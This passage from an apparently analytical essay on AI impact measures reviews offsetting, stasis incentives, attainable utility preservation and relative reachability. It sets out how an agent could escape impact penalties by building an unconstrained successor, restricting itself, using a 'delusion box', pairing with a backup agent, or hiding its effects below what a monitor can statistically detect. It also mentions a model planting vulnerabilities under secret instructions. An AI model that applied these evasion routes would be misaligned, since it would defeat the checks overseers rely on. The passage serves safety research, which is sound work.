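Arbital uses the term "stasis incentives" for a related problem, in which the AI takes control of parts of the world to keep them still. Almost anything an AI does will eventually alter the weather. An AI that expects several tasks might therefore use the first to set up a weather-control system, so that its later actions don't disturb the weather. In a more extreme version, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

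Designers could try exempting the consequences of completing the task. But if the task is to paint every car pink, this would exempt both the owners noticing the new colour and the damage from self-replicating pink nanomachines. Telling these apart seems to require knowing what people value. Arbital suggests that a short list of permitted consequences might still be enough, or that the AI could refer its largest remaining effects to its operators. For the cancer cure, the designers would have to lower the expected number of deaths used to calculate the penalty, because if they simply stopped counting deaths, the AI could kill people without penalty.

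### Does chaos force the AI to take control?

In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted massive nanotechnology, arguing that the AI would need it to cancel the butterfly effects of its own existence. Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this objection failed.

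Christiano's first reply was that the AI can always do nothing. If its goal is worth at most 1 and doing nothing scores 0, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. A reliable penalty of at least 1 for massive nanotechnology would therefore rule out such plans. Another commenter objected that doing nothing also has consequences, because the designers would react to a silent AI. But Armstrong's scheme uses a comparison world in which a random event erases the AI's output, so the designers would react the same way in both cases and silence would incur no penalty.

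This reply limits the penalty the AI will accept but not the control it will exert. The invented figures below show the difference for a task worth 1, assuming that cancelling reduces the penalty for side effects to 0.05.

| Penalty for side effects if left alone | Penalty for the act of cancelling | Score for doing nothing | Score for the task alone | Score for the task plus cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
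| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.85 |

The AI does nothing only in the third row. In the second and fourth, it takes control because doing so barely increases the penalty. Christiano's reply relies on this not happening, which he presented as a condition that designers would have to meet. Whether they could meet it depends on how hard it is to keep many varied quantities unchanged at once.

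Yudkowsky had argued that even a sealed box affects the outside world, because chaos amplifies any microscopic disturbance into larger and larger effects. In his second reply, Christiano answered, as Armstrong had, that unpredictable effects hardly change the probabilities that the penalty compares. He gave the example of a hurricane that occurs if an odd number of events out of a million happen. Changing any one event would change whether there is a hurricane, but someone who knows about that event and is unsure about the others learns almost nothing about whether the hurricane will occur.

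In a smaller version with 100 other events, each of which the AI can predict with 90 per cent confidence, adding a sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000002. With 99.9 per cent confidence in each, the change is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so the protection depends on the AI forecasting these events poorly enough.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, similarly warned that an agent that predicts consequences in detail will find that ordinary actions carry large penalties, and so will tend to do nothing. Making the agent worse at prediction is not a good remedy, because the agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

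Yudkowsky also gave an example in which the AI does foresee the effect. An AI answers "yes" to a question about a computer program, and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. The commenter wedrifid offered a less fanciful version, in which the answer proves a theorem that leads to a new energy technology, and the AI can predict the resulting social changes. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable effect of this kind was enough for his argument.

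I find this part of the objection persuasive. Christiano's first reply works only until the AI answers. After that, the AI can no longer return to the world in which it said nothing, so if the penalty accumulates over time, destroying Florida reduces the penalty still to come. Christiano then proposed counting only effects outside the box during the next hour, destroying everything in the box except the answer within that time, and reading the answer later. This removes the incentive to cancel effects after the hour, but Christiano described it as just a formal version of "stay in the box" and doubted that Armstrong's more general aim was achievable.

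Armstrong instead proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment, not the sum of deviations over time. The AI would then gain nothing by destroying Florida a week late, because the largest deviation would already have occurred. He also wanted a list of quantities that respond unpredictably to small disturbances but predictably to large ones. He expected an AI that could foresee even the small effects to do nothing. For example, it might stay silent because it predicted that news of a successful AI test would move the Dow Jones index.

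A commenter pointed out that the world will look very different in a hundred million years if people use AI for anything, so the largest deviation will be big whatever the AI does. This seems a serious problem, because once the AI expects a large deviation that it can't avoid, smaller deviations add nothing to its penalty. Penalising only the largest deviation also doesn't stop the AI from cancelling an effect before it appears, as the weather-control system would.

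### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) later observed offsetting in a very simple simulation, described in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They placed an agent on a small grid with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The desired behaviour is to remove the vase and then stay put. An offsetting agent removes the vase, collects the points and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

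The DeepMind researchers compared three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction).

They combined each baseline with several ways of measuring the distance from it. Unreachability measures how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed. Some versions counted only losses of ability, and others also counted gains.

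Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 steps per episode in the vase world. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, as measured by a standard hidden from the agent. They then averaged the results over 20 runs.

With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back. Two others avoided this, and one avoided it only some of the time. The researchers thought this inconsistency was probably because the agent's learning had not settled. With the starting-state and stepwise baselines, no version made the agent put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour.

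In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. Under one version of unreachability, a baseline state five moves away adds a penalty of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, per step before weighting. This is tiny compared with the 50 points, but the agent has already collected those points and loses nothing by moving, so even a small weight makes breaking the vase worthwhile.

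The two versions that avoided offsetting did not penalise changes the agent could reverse. The agent could always put the vase back, so removing it incurred no penalty and left nothing to cancel. In another test, however, one of these versions, based on relative reachability, led the agent to disable an off switch that would have stopped it before it reached its goal.

A second conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. The agent's task was to reach a goal square, which it could do without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led it to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. This is a small-scale stasis incentive, in which the agent prevents a change that someone else would cause.

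| Baseline | Did the agent take the sushi? | Did it put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with two of the three types of measure | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, with five of eight versions, and sometimes with a sixth |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The stepwise baseline did best because it penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the intact vase becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. In its simplest form, though, this baseline doesn't penalise delayed effects. The vase is still intact when an agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared simulated futures in which the agent did nothing further, so that putting the vase on the belt would incur a penalty for the later breakage.

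These experiments show that the incentive is real and that the choice of baseline can remove it. They provide less evidence about whether a capable agent could cancel its effects in a complicated world. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the researchers noted that exact relative reachability takes too much computation beyond such small worlds. The stepwise baseline also fails to penalise some side effects when doing nothing is dangerous. For example, an agent driving a car on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because without steering the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway.

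Alexander Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposes attainable utility preservation, also penalises each action separately to prevent offsetting. Each penalty is an absolute value, so adding another can never lower the total. Turner concluded that an agent cannot undo a penalty by acting again.

The proof covers only cancelling an effect after it has happened. An agent might still arrange the effect and its cancellation in one action, or build a successor whose later acts become part of the stepwise baseline. It might also limit itself in advance. A commenter on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* noted that an agent would accept a small loss to restrict its later abilities if reaching a goal would make it better at its other goals. The commenter thought this could happen under all three baselines.

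### When is cancelling desirable?

People often want an agent to cancel its effects. If it builds a chemical plant that could leak, it should also build the containment system. Lindner and colleagues discuss a simpler case, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping and should then close it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase. But under a stepwise baseline that takes future effects into account, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty.

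Turner accepts this drawback so that the agent is never rewarded for cancelling effects afterwards. Designers then don't have to tell the agent which effects to cancel. The approach also works fairly well for the chemical plant if the agent can include the containment system from the start, because a safe design incurs a smaller penalty than a dangerous one. It works badly when the danger has to come before the safeguard, as with the door.

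But allowing the agent to build in its safeguards also carries a risk. A cancer cure that also killed each patient on the day the cancer would have could count as low-impact for the same reason as the contained plant. In both cases the agent prevents a change that the rest of its plan would have caused, but people want it to prevent only the leak, not the extra years of life.

Lindner and colleagues tried to separate the effects an agent should cancel from those it should leave alone by asking what role each effect plays in the task. The agent should cancel the side effects of opening the door, which is only a means of getting to the shop, but it should leave the intact vase on the conveyor belt alone because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. A penalty that measures only distance from a baseline doesn't take an effect's role into account.

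In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task stayed done. The agent would lose that reward if it broke the vase, while the inaction baseline would still encourage it to close the door. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for other harm. Some tasks have no clear finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved.

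The cancer example suggests a fourth objection. A continuing reward can discourage an AI from putting the vase back, because that undoes the task itself. But an AI that cured cancer and then killed other people to hold the death figures constant would still collect the full reward, because the cured patients would remain alive and cancer-free.

### What does a guarantee on harm cover?

Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the penalty weight λ in response to its results. This might seem to avoid these difficulties, since harmful cancelling would make the penalty heavier. The method also does not reduce the penalty when an agent undoes earlier effects, because it compares each action with a default in the same situation, much as the stepwise baseline does.

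They proved a limit on the average harm. Let α be the target rate, λ₀ the starting weight, λ̄ the weight at which the agent always chooses the default, and η the size of the adjustments. After n actions,

average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

Each action has a harm score between 0 and 1, and the theorem assumes that the default causes no harm. If the target is, for example, 5 per cent, the adjustment size is 0.1 and the gap between the two weights is 1, the limit is 16 per cent after 100 actions and about 5.1 per cent after 10,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

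In the software-repair experiment, the stronger model wrote three patches for each of 300 problems. It wrote about half of the most thorough patches under secret instructions to insert a vulnerability. A weaker model scored each patch in ten calls. Always choosing the most thorough patch let through vulnerabilities in 55 per cent of cases and solved 29 per cent of the problems. With a target of 5 per cent, the method let through vulnerabilities in exactly 5 per cent of cases and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems, while always choosing the default solved 12 per cent.

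This guarantee covers an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that caused one disaster in a thousand actions would be well within a 5 per cent target. Delay also weakens the guarantee, because the limit rises by D/n if news of harm can arrive up to D actions late. The early limit is therefore nearly useless for harm that appears only after many thousands of actions.

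A more basic limitation is that the overseers may barely notice some harmful effects. Suppose a harmful action gains the agent 1 point and changes the overseers' combined score by only 0.001. Deterring it would require a weight of 1,000. With the adjustment size and target above, each observed harm raises the weight by 0.095, so reaching 1,000 from zero would take more than 10,000 observed harms. A weight that high would also block almost every useful action that the overseers could distinguish from the default.

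The theorem excludes harmful actions that leave every score unchanged, and it also assumes that someone observes the harm afterwards. Observing the harm was easy in the experiment, because the researchers knew which patches contained vulnerabilities. But if a successor keeps every measured quantity on course, the observed harm might be zero, and the method would then lower the weight after each action. Overman and Bayati prove a version for inaccurate observations, in which the limit rises by the largest possible error. If a completely harmful action can look completely harmless, that error is 1, and the limit exceeds 100 per cent.

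The experiment also did not test whether an agent learns to cancel its effects under the penalty. The researchers generated the patches and scores once, then replayed the selection at each target, so the agent could not adapt its patches to the penalty. An agent that could adapt would have a reason to write harmful patches that the overseers scored the same as the default.

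## What does an agent gain by having a successor do the work?

An agent gains nothing by having a successor do its work if the impact penalty measures changes in the world, but it can gain a lot if the penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities. Armstrong worked this out in 2020, in a series of blog posts about penalties that other researchers had proposed after he proposed his own.

Twenty billion questions measures changes relative to a world in which the agent stayed off. As Armstrong (2020) explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the penalty is therefore the same whether the agent moves a stock exchange itself, uses a successor as a tool or lets the successor act independently. An agent might still want a successor that is better at keeping the monitored variables unchanged, or one that works too far away to affect any of them. But it would benefit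 just as much from acquiring the skill or travelling there itself.

Armstrong calls a penalty indexical if its definition refers to one particular agent. Suppose a bank tells Alice that the vault must stay shut. If she hires Bob to open it, she breaks the rule. If the bank tells her only that she must never be *able* to open the vault, she can hire Bob without breaking the rule, as long as Bob doesn't take orders from her.

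### Penalties on what an agent could do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an indexical penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed it in *Conservative Agency* (2019) for situations where people give an agent a reward, see it make mistakes and then correct the reward. The correction comes too late if the agent has already smashed expensive factory equipment, so they wanted the agent to remain able to pursue whatever reward the designers eventually settle on. Nobody knows that reward in advance, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, because abilities to pursue different goals tend to go together. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor.

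The designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N, which the agent uses only to calculate the penalty. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the return on R_i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did whatever was best for R_i. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, noop)|

where "noop" means doing nothing for one step, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximises

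R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is its ordinary reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, noop). For example, suppose that doing nothing would leave the agent able to earn 4 on one auxiliary reward and 6 on another, and that some action would change these to 5 and 3. The penalty is 1 + 3 = 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.5 the action costs the agent 0.2.

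AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. By hiding in the factory, it could earn more of every auxiliary reward than if it were switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agents generally completed their tasks without side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, and as few as five random rewards were enough. However, the simplest version failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With their discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent is on has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 if the agent stays on forever. The total is 249 if the agent does nothing for one step and disables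 the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250. To fix this, they used rollouts, which compare how events would unfold if the agent did nothing for several more steps.

The formula is still in use, since Overman and Bayati adapted it by replacing the agent's Q-values with scores from outside overseers.

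Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is also indexical, because it measures which states the agent itself can reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor. If the agent is in state s_t and the baseline state is s′_t, the penalty is

average over all states s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

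Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses count.

Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all states because a penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for every irreversible action. Such a penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In one of their tests, a box stood between the agent and its goal. Any push was irreversible, because it left the agent on the other side of the box, but pushing the box into a corner made far more states unreachable than pushing it sideways. An agent with the simpler penalty took the shortest route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took a slightly longer route and pushed the box sideways.

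### Two buttons and two robots

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) uses a grid with a blue button and a red button. A robot gets a reward of 1, discounted for delay, the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The penalty is defined by a single auxiliary reward, which is 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button.

If the robot is d steps from the red button, the most it can expect from the auxiliary reward is γ^d. It starts eight steps away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable value is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Armstrong uses the inaction baseline, which stays at 0.43 because nothing happens on the grid if the robot does nothing. At first he penalises only values above that baseline.

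| Steps from the red button | Attainable value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The short route to the blue button takes nine steps and passes beside the red one. If each of the first seven steps brings the robot one step closer to the red button, the penalties add up to about 1.7, while the reward at the end is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. A winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 steps, which reduces the reward to 0.05. If the penalty has a high weight, the robot takes the corridor.

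The robot can also build a second robot from parts next to it and send that one along the short route. If building takes five turns, the successor presses the blue button on turn 14 and the reward is worth 0.23, more than four times what the robot would earn by walking the long way. Building the successor is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The penalty stays at zero throughout, even when the successor is beside the red button. The successor could then step on the button in one move, so its own attainable value is 0.9, but the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot is still eight steps away.

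This works only if the first robot cannot give the successor orders. If the successor would obey a shout of "go south!", shouting would be the first robot's best way of getting the red button pressed. The first robot's attainable value would rise to 0.9 and the penalty to 0.47. To escape the penalty, the agent must give up some control over its successor, just as Alice must hire someone who won't take orders from her.

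One remedy is to include the successor's attainable value in the penalty. Armstrong objected that designers would first have to define a successor and work out what it *could* do. Momentum prevents a boulder rolling past the red button from turning towards it, and a fixed program can prevent a robot from turning too. He saw no clear way to count the robot's unused options without also counting the boulder's.

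### What if the successor becomes powerful?

In this grid the successor gains only a shorter walk. Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), from the same series, gives an example in which the successor gains the kind of power AUP is supposed to prevent. The robot is in a long corridor lined with alcoves, some of which contain glowing squares. Any robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting, so a robot's attainable value depends on its distance from the nearest glowing square.

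At the start that distance is two moves, and teleporting to the button takes a third. With γ = 0.9, the robot's attainable value is 0.9³ (0.73) times the auxiliary reward. AUP penalises the robot for moving a step closer, which would raise this to 0.81, and for moving a step further away, which would lower it to 0.66. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a glowing square, and reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, as the designers wanted.

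But if there are parts for a second robot nearby, the first robot can build it without getting any closer to a glowing square, then do nothing. The successor goes straight to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. Armstrong calculated that this is worth doing if walking would take at least three turns longer than building. The penalty has been zero at every step, even though there is now a robot in the corridor that can go anywhere.

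### Does the method work outside these grids?

With a stepwise baseline, an agent that has a successor do the work can avoid any penalty except while building the successor, whichever measure of distance is used. This baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so once the successor is running, the agent can do nothing and incur no further penalty, whatever the successor does. Armstrong pointed out that this is true even if the measure compares the answers to twenty billion questions about the world.

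Armstrong argued that this penalty can be zero too. Suppose for simplicity that building the successor takes a single action. Q_i(s, build) is then the return on R_i that the agent could expect if it built the successor and then did everything it could to maximise R_i. Now suppose the successor watches the agent and would dismantle itself if the agent ever started pursuing R_i. The agent could then achieve as much of R_i as it could have without a successor, so Q_i(s, build) = Q_i(s, noop) for every auxiliary reward, and the sum is zero. The agent never actually pursues R_i, so the successor never dismantles itself.

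Self-dismantling is the simplest example, but a successor that would help or hinder the agent by the right amount would have the same effect. A commenter on the *Appendix* suggested that the gap arises because the calculation hypothetically changes the agent's goals but treats the successor as known, and Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

The successor has to balance only one auxiliary reward at a time, because it can see which one the agent is pursuing in the imagined case. This is easier than keeping a thousand measured quantities unchanged at once. A longer list of auxiliary rewards gives the successor more cases to prepare for, but they never occur together.

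The argument relies on several assumptions. The successor has to be able to observe the agent's policy. It must have a way of pursuing the main goal that doesn't earn more of any auxiliary reward than the agent could have earned alone. The agent has to fix the successor's program early, because an almost finished robot that the agent could still reprogram would be a useful tool and would raise the agent's attainable values. Building the successor also uses up resources, which the successor may have to replace.

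Armstrong admitted that his argument was most open to criticism at the building stage. He had worked out by hand how to build the successor in small grids, and nobody had proved it impossible elsewhere, so he expected a superintelligent agent to manage it in most situations. This guess seems reasonable but is unproven. A real agent would have to obtain parts, test its design and run the successor somewhere, and any of these steps might change what it could achieve.

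Almost any useful action carries some penalty, however, so building a successor only has to carry a smaller penalty than the alternatives, not a penalty of exactly zero. An intelligent successor could also adjust the agent's attainable values far more precisely than most ordinary actions could. Armstrong therefore thought that building one might often be the best way for an agent to reduce its penalty.

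### Limits on gaining power and on losing it

With the inaction baseline, a successor can undermine a penalty on gaining power, but a penalty on losing power still works. An agent and its successor, working together, can always achieve at least as much as the agent can with the successor's program fixed. So if the agent's own attainable value stays above some minimum, the pair's does too, but the pair's value can exceed a maximum that the agent's own value stays below.

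Armstrong illustrates the limit on losses with a robot that has to give its legs to the successor. The red button is now 15 steps away, so the robot's attainable value at the start is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. If it gives its legs to a successor that ignores its orders, it can no longer reach the button, so its attainable value falls to zero, which adds a penalty of 0.21. Having the successor press the button doesn't solve the problem, because the button gives its reward only once and the attainable value would still be zero afterwards. The robot has to build a successor that it could still order to press the button, which keeps the ability that the penalty was supposed to preserve.

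Under AUP, the successor must be obedient enough to keep the agent's attainable value from falling below the baseline, but not so helpful that it raises that value above the baseline. In Armstrong's example, the successor stays within eight squares of the red button and would take exactly eight turns to reach it if the agent gave the order. He compares this to carrying a bank card but very little cash.

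Some restriction on gains remains. If the short corridor ran directly over the red button, the first robot would only have to wait for the auxiliary reward as the successor approached. Its own attainable value would therefore rise towards 1, and it would incur a penalty. So the successor cannot freely press the red button. But while the original rule was against being able to press the button, the successor can gain any amount of power to press it, as long as it doesn't use that power.

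Suppose we change the example so that a robot earns the auxiliary reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A successor programmed to stay for exactly two turns can cross without a penalty. The first robot would be penalized for crossing even if it also intended to stay for two turns, because its attainable value is based on what it would do if it were trying to earn the auxiliary reward.

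The table gives Armstrong's conclusions about whether a successor can neutralise each penalty.

| Penalty | What it measures | With the stepwise baseline | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a list of world variables | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses in the agent's ability to reach states | Yes | No |
| AUP | Gains and losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards | Yes | Mostly |

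The difference between relative reachability and AUP depends on whether they count gains or losses, and designers can set either one to count both. Armstrong thought the result was worse for the spirit of AUP, because AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, whereas relative reachability was meant to ensure the agent kept enough of it.

He also remarked that a successor turns AUP into something like his older scheme, "twenty billion questions". The agent and its successor have to keep the auxiliary rewards from rising too far, just as an agent under the older scheme has to keep the listed variables steady. But that list was supposed to be varied enough to expose an early bid for power, whereas an AUP designer might choose thirty rewards at random. Armstrong warned that unless these rewards are as sensitive as the list, a successor could become very powerful while hardly affecting them and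 then take full control of them, the same problem he described in 2012, but with a much shorter list.

### Can an agent do this without a successor?

An agent can also escape the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it could do later. Suppose the robot disables its ability to turn while walking. It can then walk down the short corridor right past the red button without raising its attainable value, because it can no longer turn to step on the button. Armstrong considered this the general problem and the successor a particularly clear example of it.

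In an extreme version, the agent seals itself inside its successor. The successor promises to obey certain orders, which keeps the agent's attainable values where they should be, but the agent never gives those orders. Armstrong described the result as the original agent with fewer restrictions.

Not every self-imposed restriction is dangerous. If a robot really cannot turn, it is less able to press the red button, and nobody else has gained that ability, so the penalty has arguably worked. But a robot that could teleport anywhere *except* to the red button would have almost unlimited power to do everything else, even though its attainable value for the red button would be no higher than before. A monitor that searched only for a second robot would miss this case.

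### Krakovna's and Turner's replies

Krakovna, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argued that it was unhelpful to discuss the stepwise baseline without rollouts, because it then misses *all* delayed effects, whether or not the agent builds a successor. With rollouts, the penalty at the moment of creation compares an imagined future in which the agent builds the successor and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. Everything the successor later does happens only in the first future, so the agent should incur a penalty for it immediately.

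This comparison fails in the two-button example because the successor never touches the red button. Krakovna thought designers could prevent this by choosing auxiliary rewards that any successor would earn, such as a reward for being in any state other than the one before the agent built the successor.

Armstrong replied that rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the successor. The results for the inaction baseline then apply, so the successor could not press the red button but could still learn to teleport. If the agent follows a policy other than doing nothing in the rollouts, the result is worse, because the successor could behave well in the rollouts and do as it liked in reality, where it would see that the agent wasn't following that policy.

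Armstrong also objected that Krakovna's proposal required a definition of a successor, which he thought nobody would ever find. Krakovna answered that designers need only be able to recognise the starting state. This seems right, but an agent rewarded for being in any other state would also get the reward if a chair had moved, so the reward wouldn't single out the creation of a successor.

His other objection was that penalizing the creation of a successor isn't enough, because the penalty must also be larger than the penalty for the alternatives. Suppose an agent could do a task itself in 100 steps, each with a penalty of 0.1, or build a successor for a single penalty of 2. The steps would add up to a penalty of 10, so the agent would build the successor. Doing nothing would bring a smaller penalty than either, but designers who want the agent to be useful have to set the weight low enough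 that some plan is worth its penalty.

Krakovna agreed that this comparison mattered, and added a reason why building a successor might be the better option for the agent. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline can penalise an agent driving on a winding road every time it turns the wheel, because each turn prevents a crash that would otherwise happen. An agent that hands over to a successor would avoid these repeated penalties. Krakovna saw the repeated penalties as a general fault in rollouts that researchers needed to fix.

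Turner welcomed Armstrong's argument. In a comment on the *Appendix*, Turner wrote that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

Turner later described a similar failure that needs no second robot. An agent could use a "delusion box", a device that holds the agent's attainable values for the auxiliary rewards constant while the agent gains catastrophic amounts of power. The box works by controlling the numbers that go into the penalty. As far as Turner could tell, it would also defeat relative reachability.

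Turner proposed solving the problem by replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own reward, so that the agent would be penalised for getting better at its own task. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatening to fire them if production capacity goes up. A critic asked whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours would count as increasing capacity.

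Krakovna thought this version would set the reward and the penalty directly against each other, so that the agent would either do nothing or pursue its reward as if there were no penalty. It also wouldn't prevent side effects. For example, suppose an AI earns its reward by designing new viruses. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at designing them, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if that left its abilities unchanged. Turner accepted that the equations had shortcomings but still thought that seeking power might be the main way a very capable system would cause harm.

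I find Krakovna's objection to the new version convincing, but the old version is still flawed. Random auxiliary rewards discourage many ordinary side effects, as the grid experiments showed, but they remain vulnerable to a successor or a delusion box.

### Two agents that back each other up

Two agents can also each appear to have no impact if each is ready to replace the other, a problem Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing. Suppose two AIs normally share a task, but if either fails, the other does all of it. Each compares its own work with what would happen if it did nothing. Since the other would step in and do almost the same thing, each concludes that it makes almost no difference.

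Suppose two AIs share a task that changes the world by 100 units on some scale, and each is 99 per cent certain to take over the work if the other stops. If either one did nothing, the expected change would still be 99 units, so each counts its own impact as 1 unit. Their measured impacts add up to 2 units, although together they change the world by 100.

An agent could create this situation for itself by building a backup in one round of work. Building it seems to have little impact, because the two together do only what the agent would have done alone. In the next round the backup already exists, so each of the two can treat its own contribution as negligible. Designers could make the agent count the backup's later effects in the first round, but Arbital notes that planning across rounds might also bring back the incentive to take control of the weather early.

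A penalty on world variables can have this problem too, if only one of the two agents is off in the comparison world. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the comparison world contains neither the AI nor any backup it builds, so the penalty covers the work of both. But if people build the two AIs separately and give each its own on signal, each AI's comparison world still contains the other. To measure their joint impact, the designers would have to compare the actual world with one in which both were off, so they would need to know in advance which agents would do each other's work.

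## What does the theory of hidden messages say about what a monitor can detect?

Steganography is the practice of hiding that a message exists. Encryption hides only the contents, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted letter knows that the writers have a secret. Research on steganography usually starts from a problem that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can exchange letters, but the warden reads every one and allows only those that seem innocent, so their letters must look like those of prisoners who are planning nothing.

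Much like the warden, a monitor with a list of measured quantities has a rough description of ordinary readings and must judge from the readings alone whether something else is going on. If an agent cancels its effects imperfectly, it leaves a small residue in the readings, and the theory of hidden messages gives the smallest residue that the best possible test can detect.

### When the match is exact

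Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, calls a hiding system perfect if altered messages have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary ones. Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, proposed measuring any mismatch by relative entropy. If an outcome x has probability P₀(x) in ordinary traffic and P₁(x) in altered traffic, the relative entropy is

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) ln(P₀(x)/P₁(x))

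where the sum runs over all outcomes. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a hidden message is perfectly secure when D = 0.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is zero when every combination of values on the list has the same probability whether the AI is on or off. This is Cachin's criterion, with "AI off" as the ordinary traffic and "AI on" as the altered traffic. An AI that incurs no penalty is therefore perfectly hidden from anyone who sees only the list.

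A test can go wrong by raising a false alarm, with probability α, or by missing a real case, with probability β. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a standard result about the best possible test:

α + β = 1 − V

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the distributions are identical, V is zero and the two error rates add up to 1, so a monitor could do equally well by tossing a coin. Because the readings then contain no information about whether the AI is on, the monitor would need different data rather than more computing power or better statistics.

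The same idea applies to control systems. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) calls interference with a noisy system strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. The definition does not depend on a particular detector, because one detector might catch interference that another misses.

V also reflects changes that barely affect the maximum in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. For the AI that forced the first of ten yes/no variables to be "yes", V is 0.5. A monitor that raised the alarm whenever the first variable was "yes" would always detect this AI, but it would also raise a false alarm half the time.

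### A shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation

An exact match requires exact knowledge of what ordinary data look like, and Ker questions whether that is realistic. Suppose instead that an agent leaves one quantity slightly too high, by 0.01 of its ordinary standard deviation. The average of n independent readings has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. The shift equals three standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

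0.01 = 3/√n, so n = 90,000

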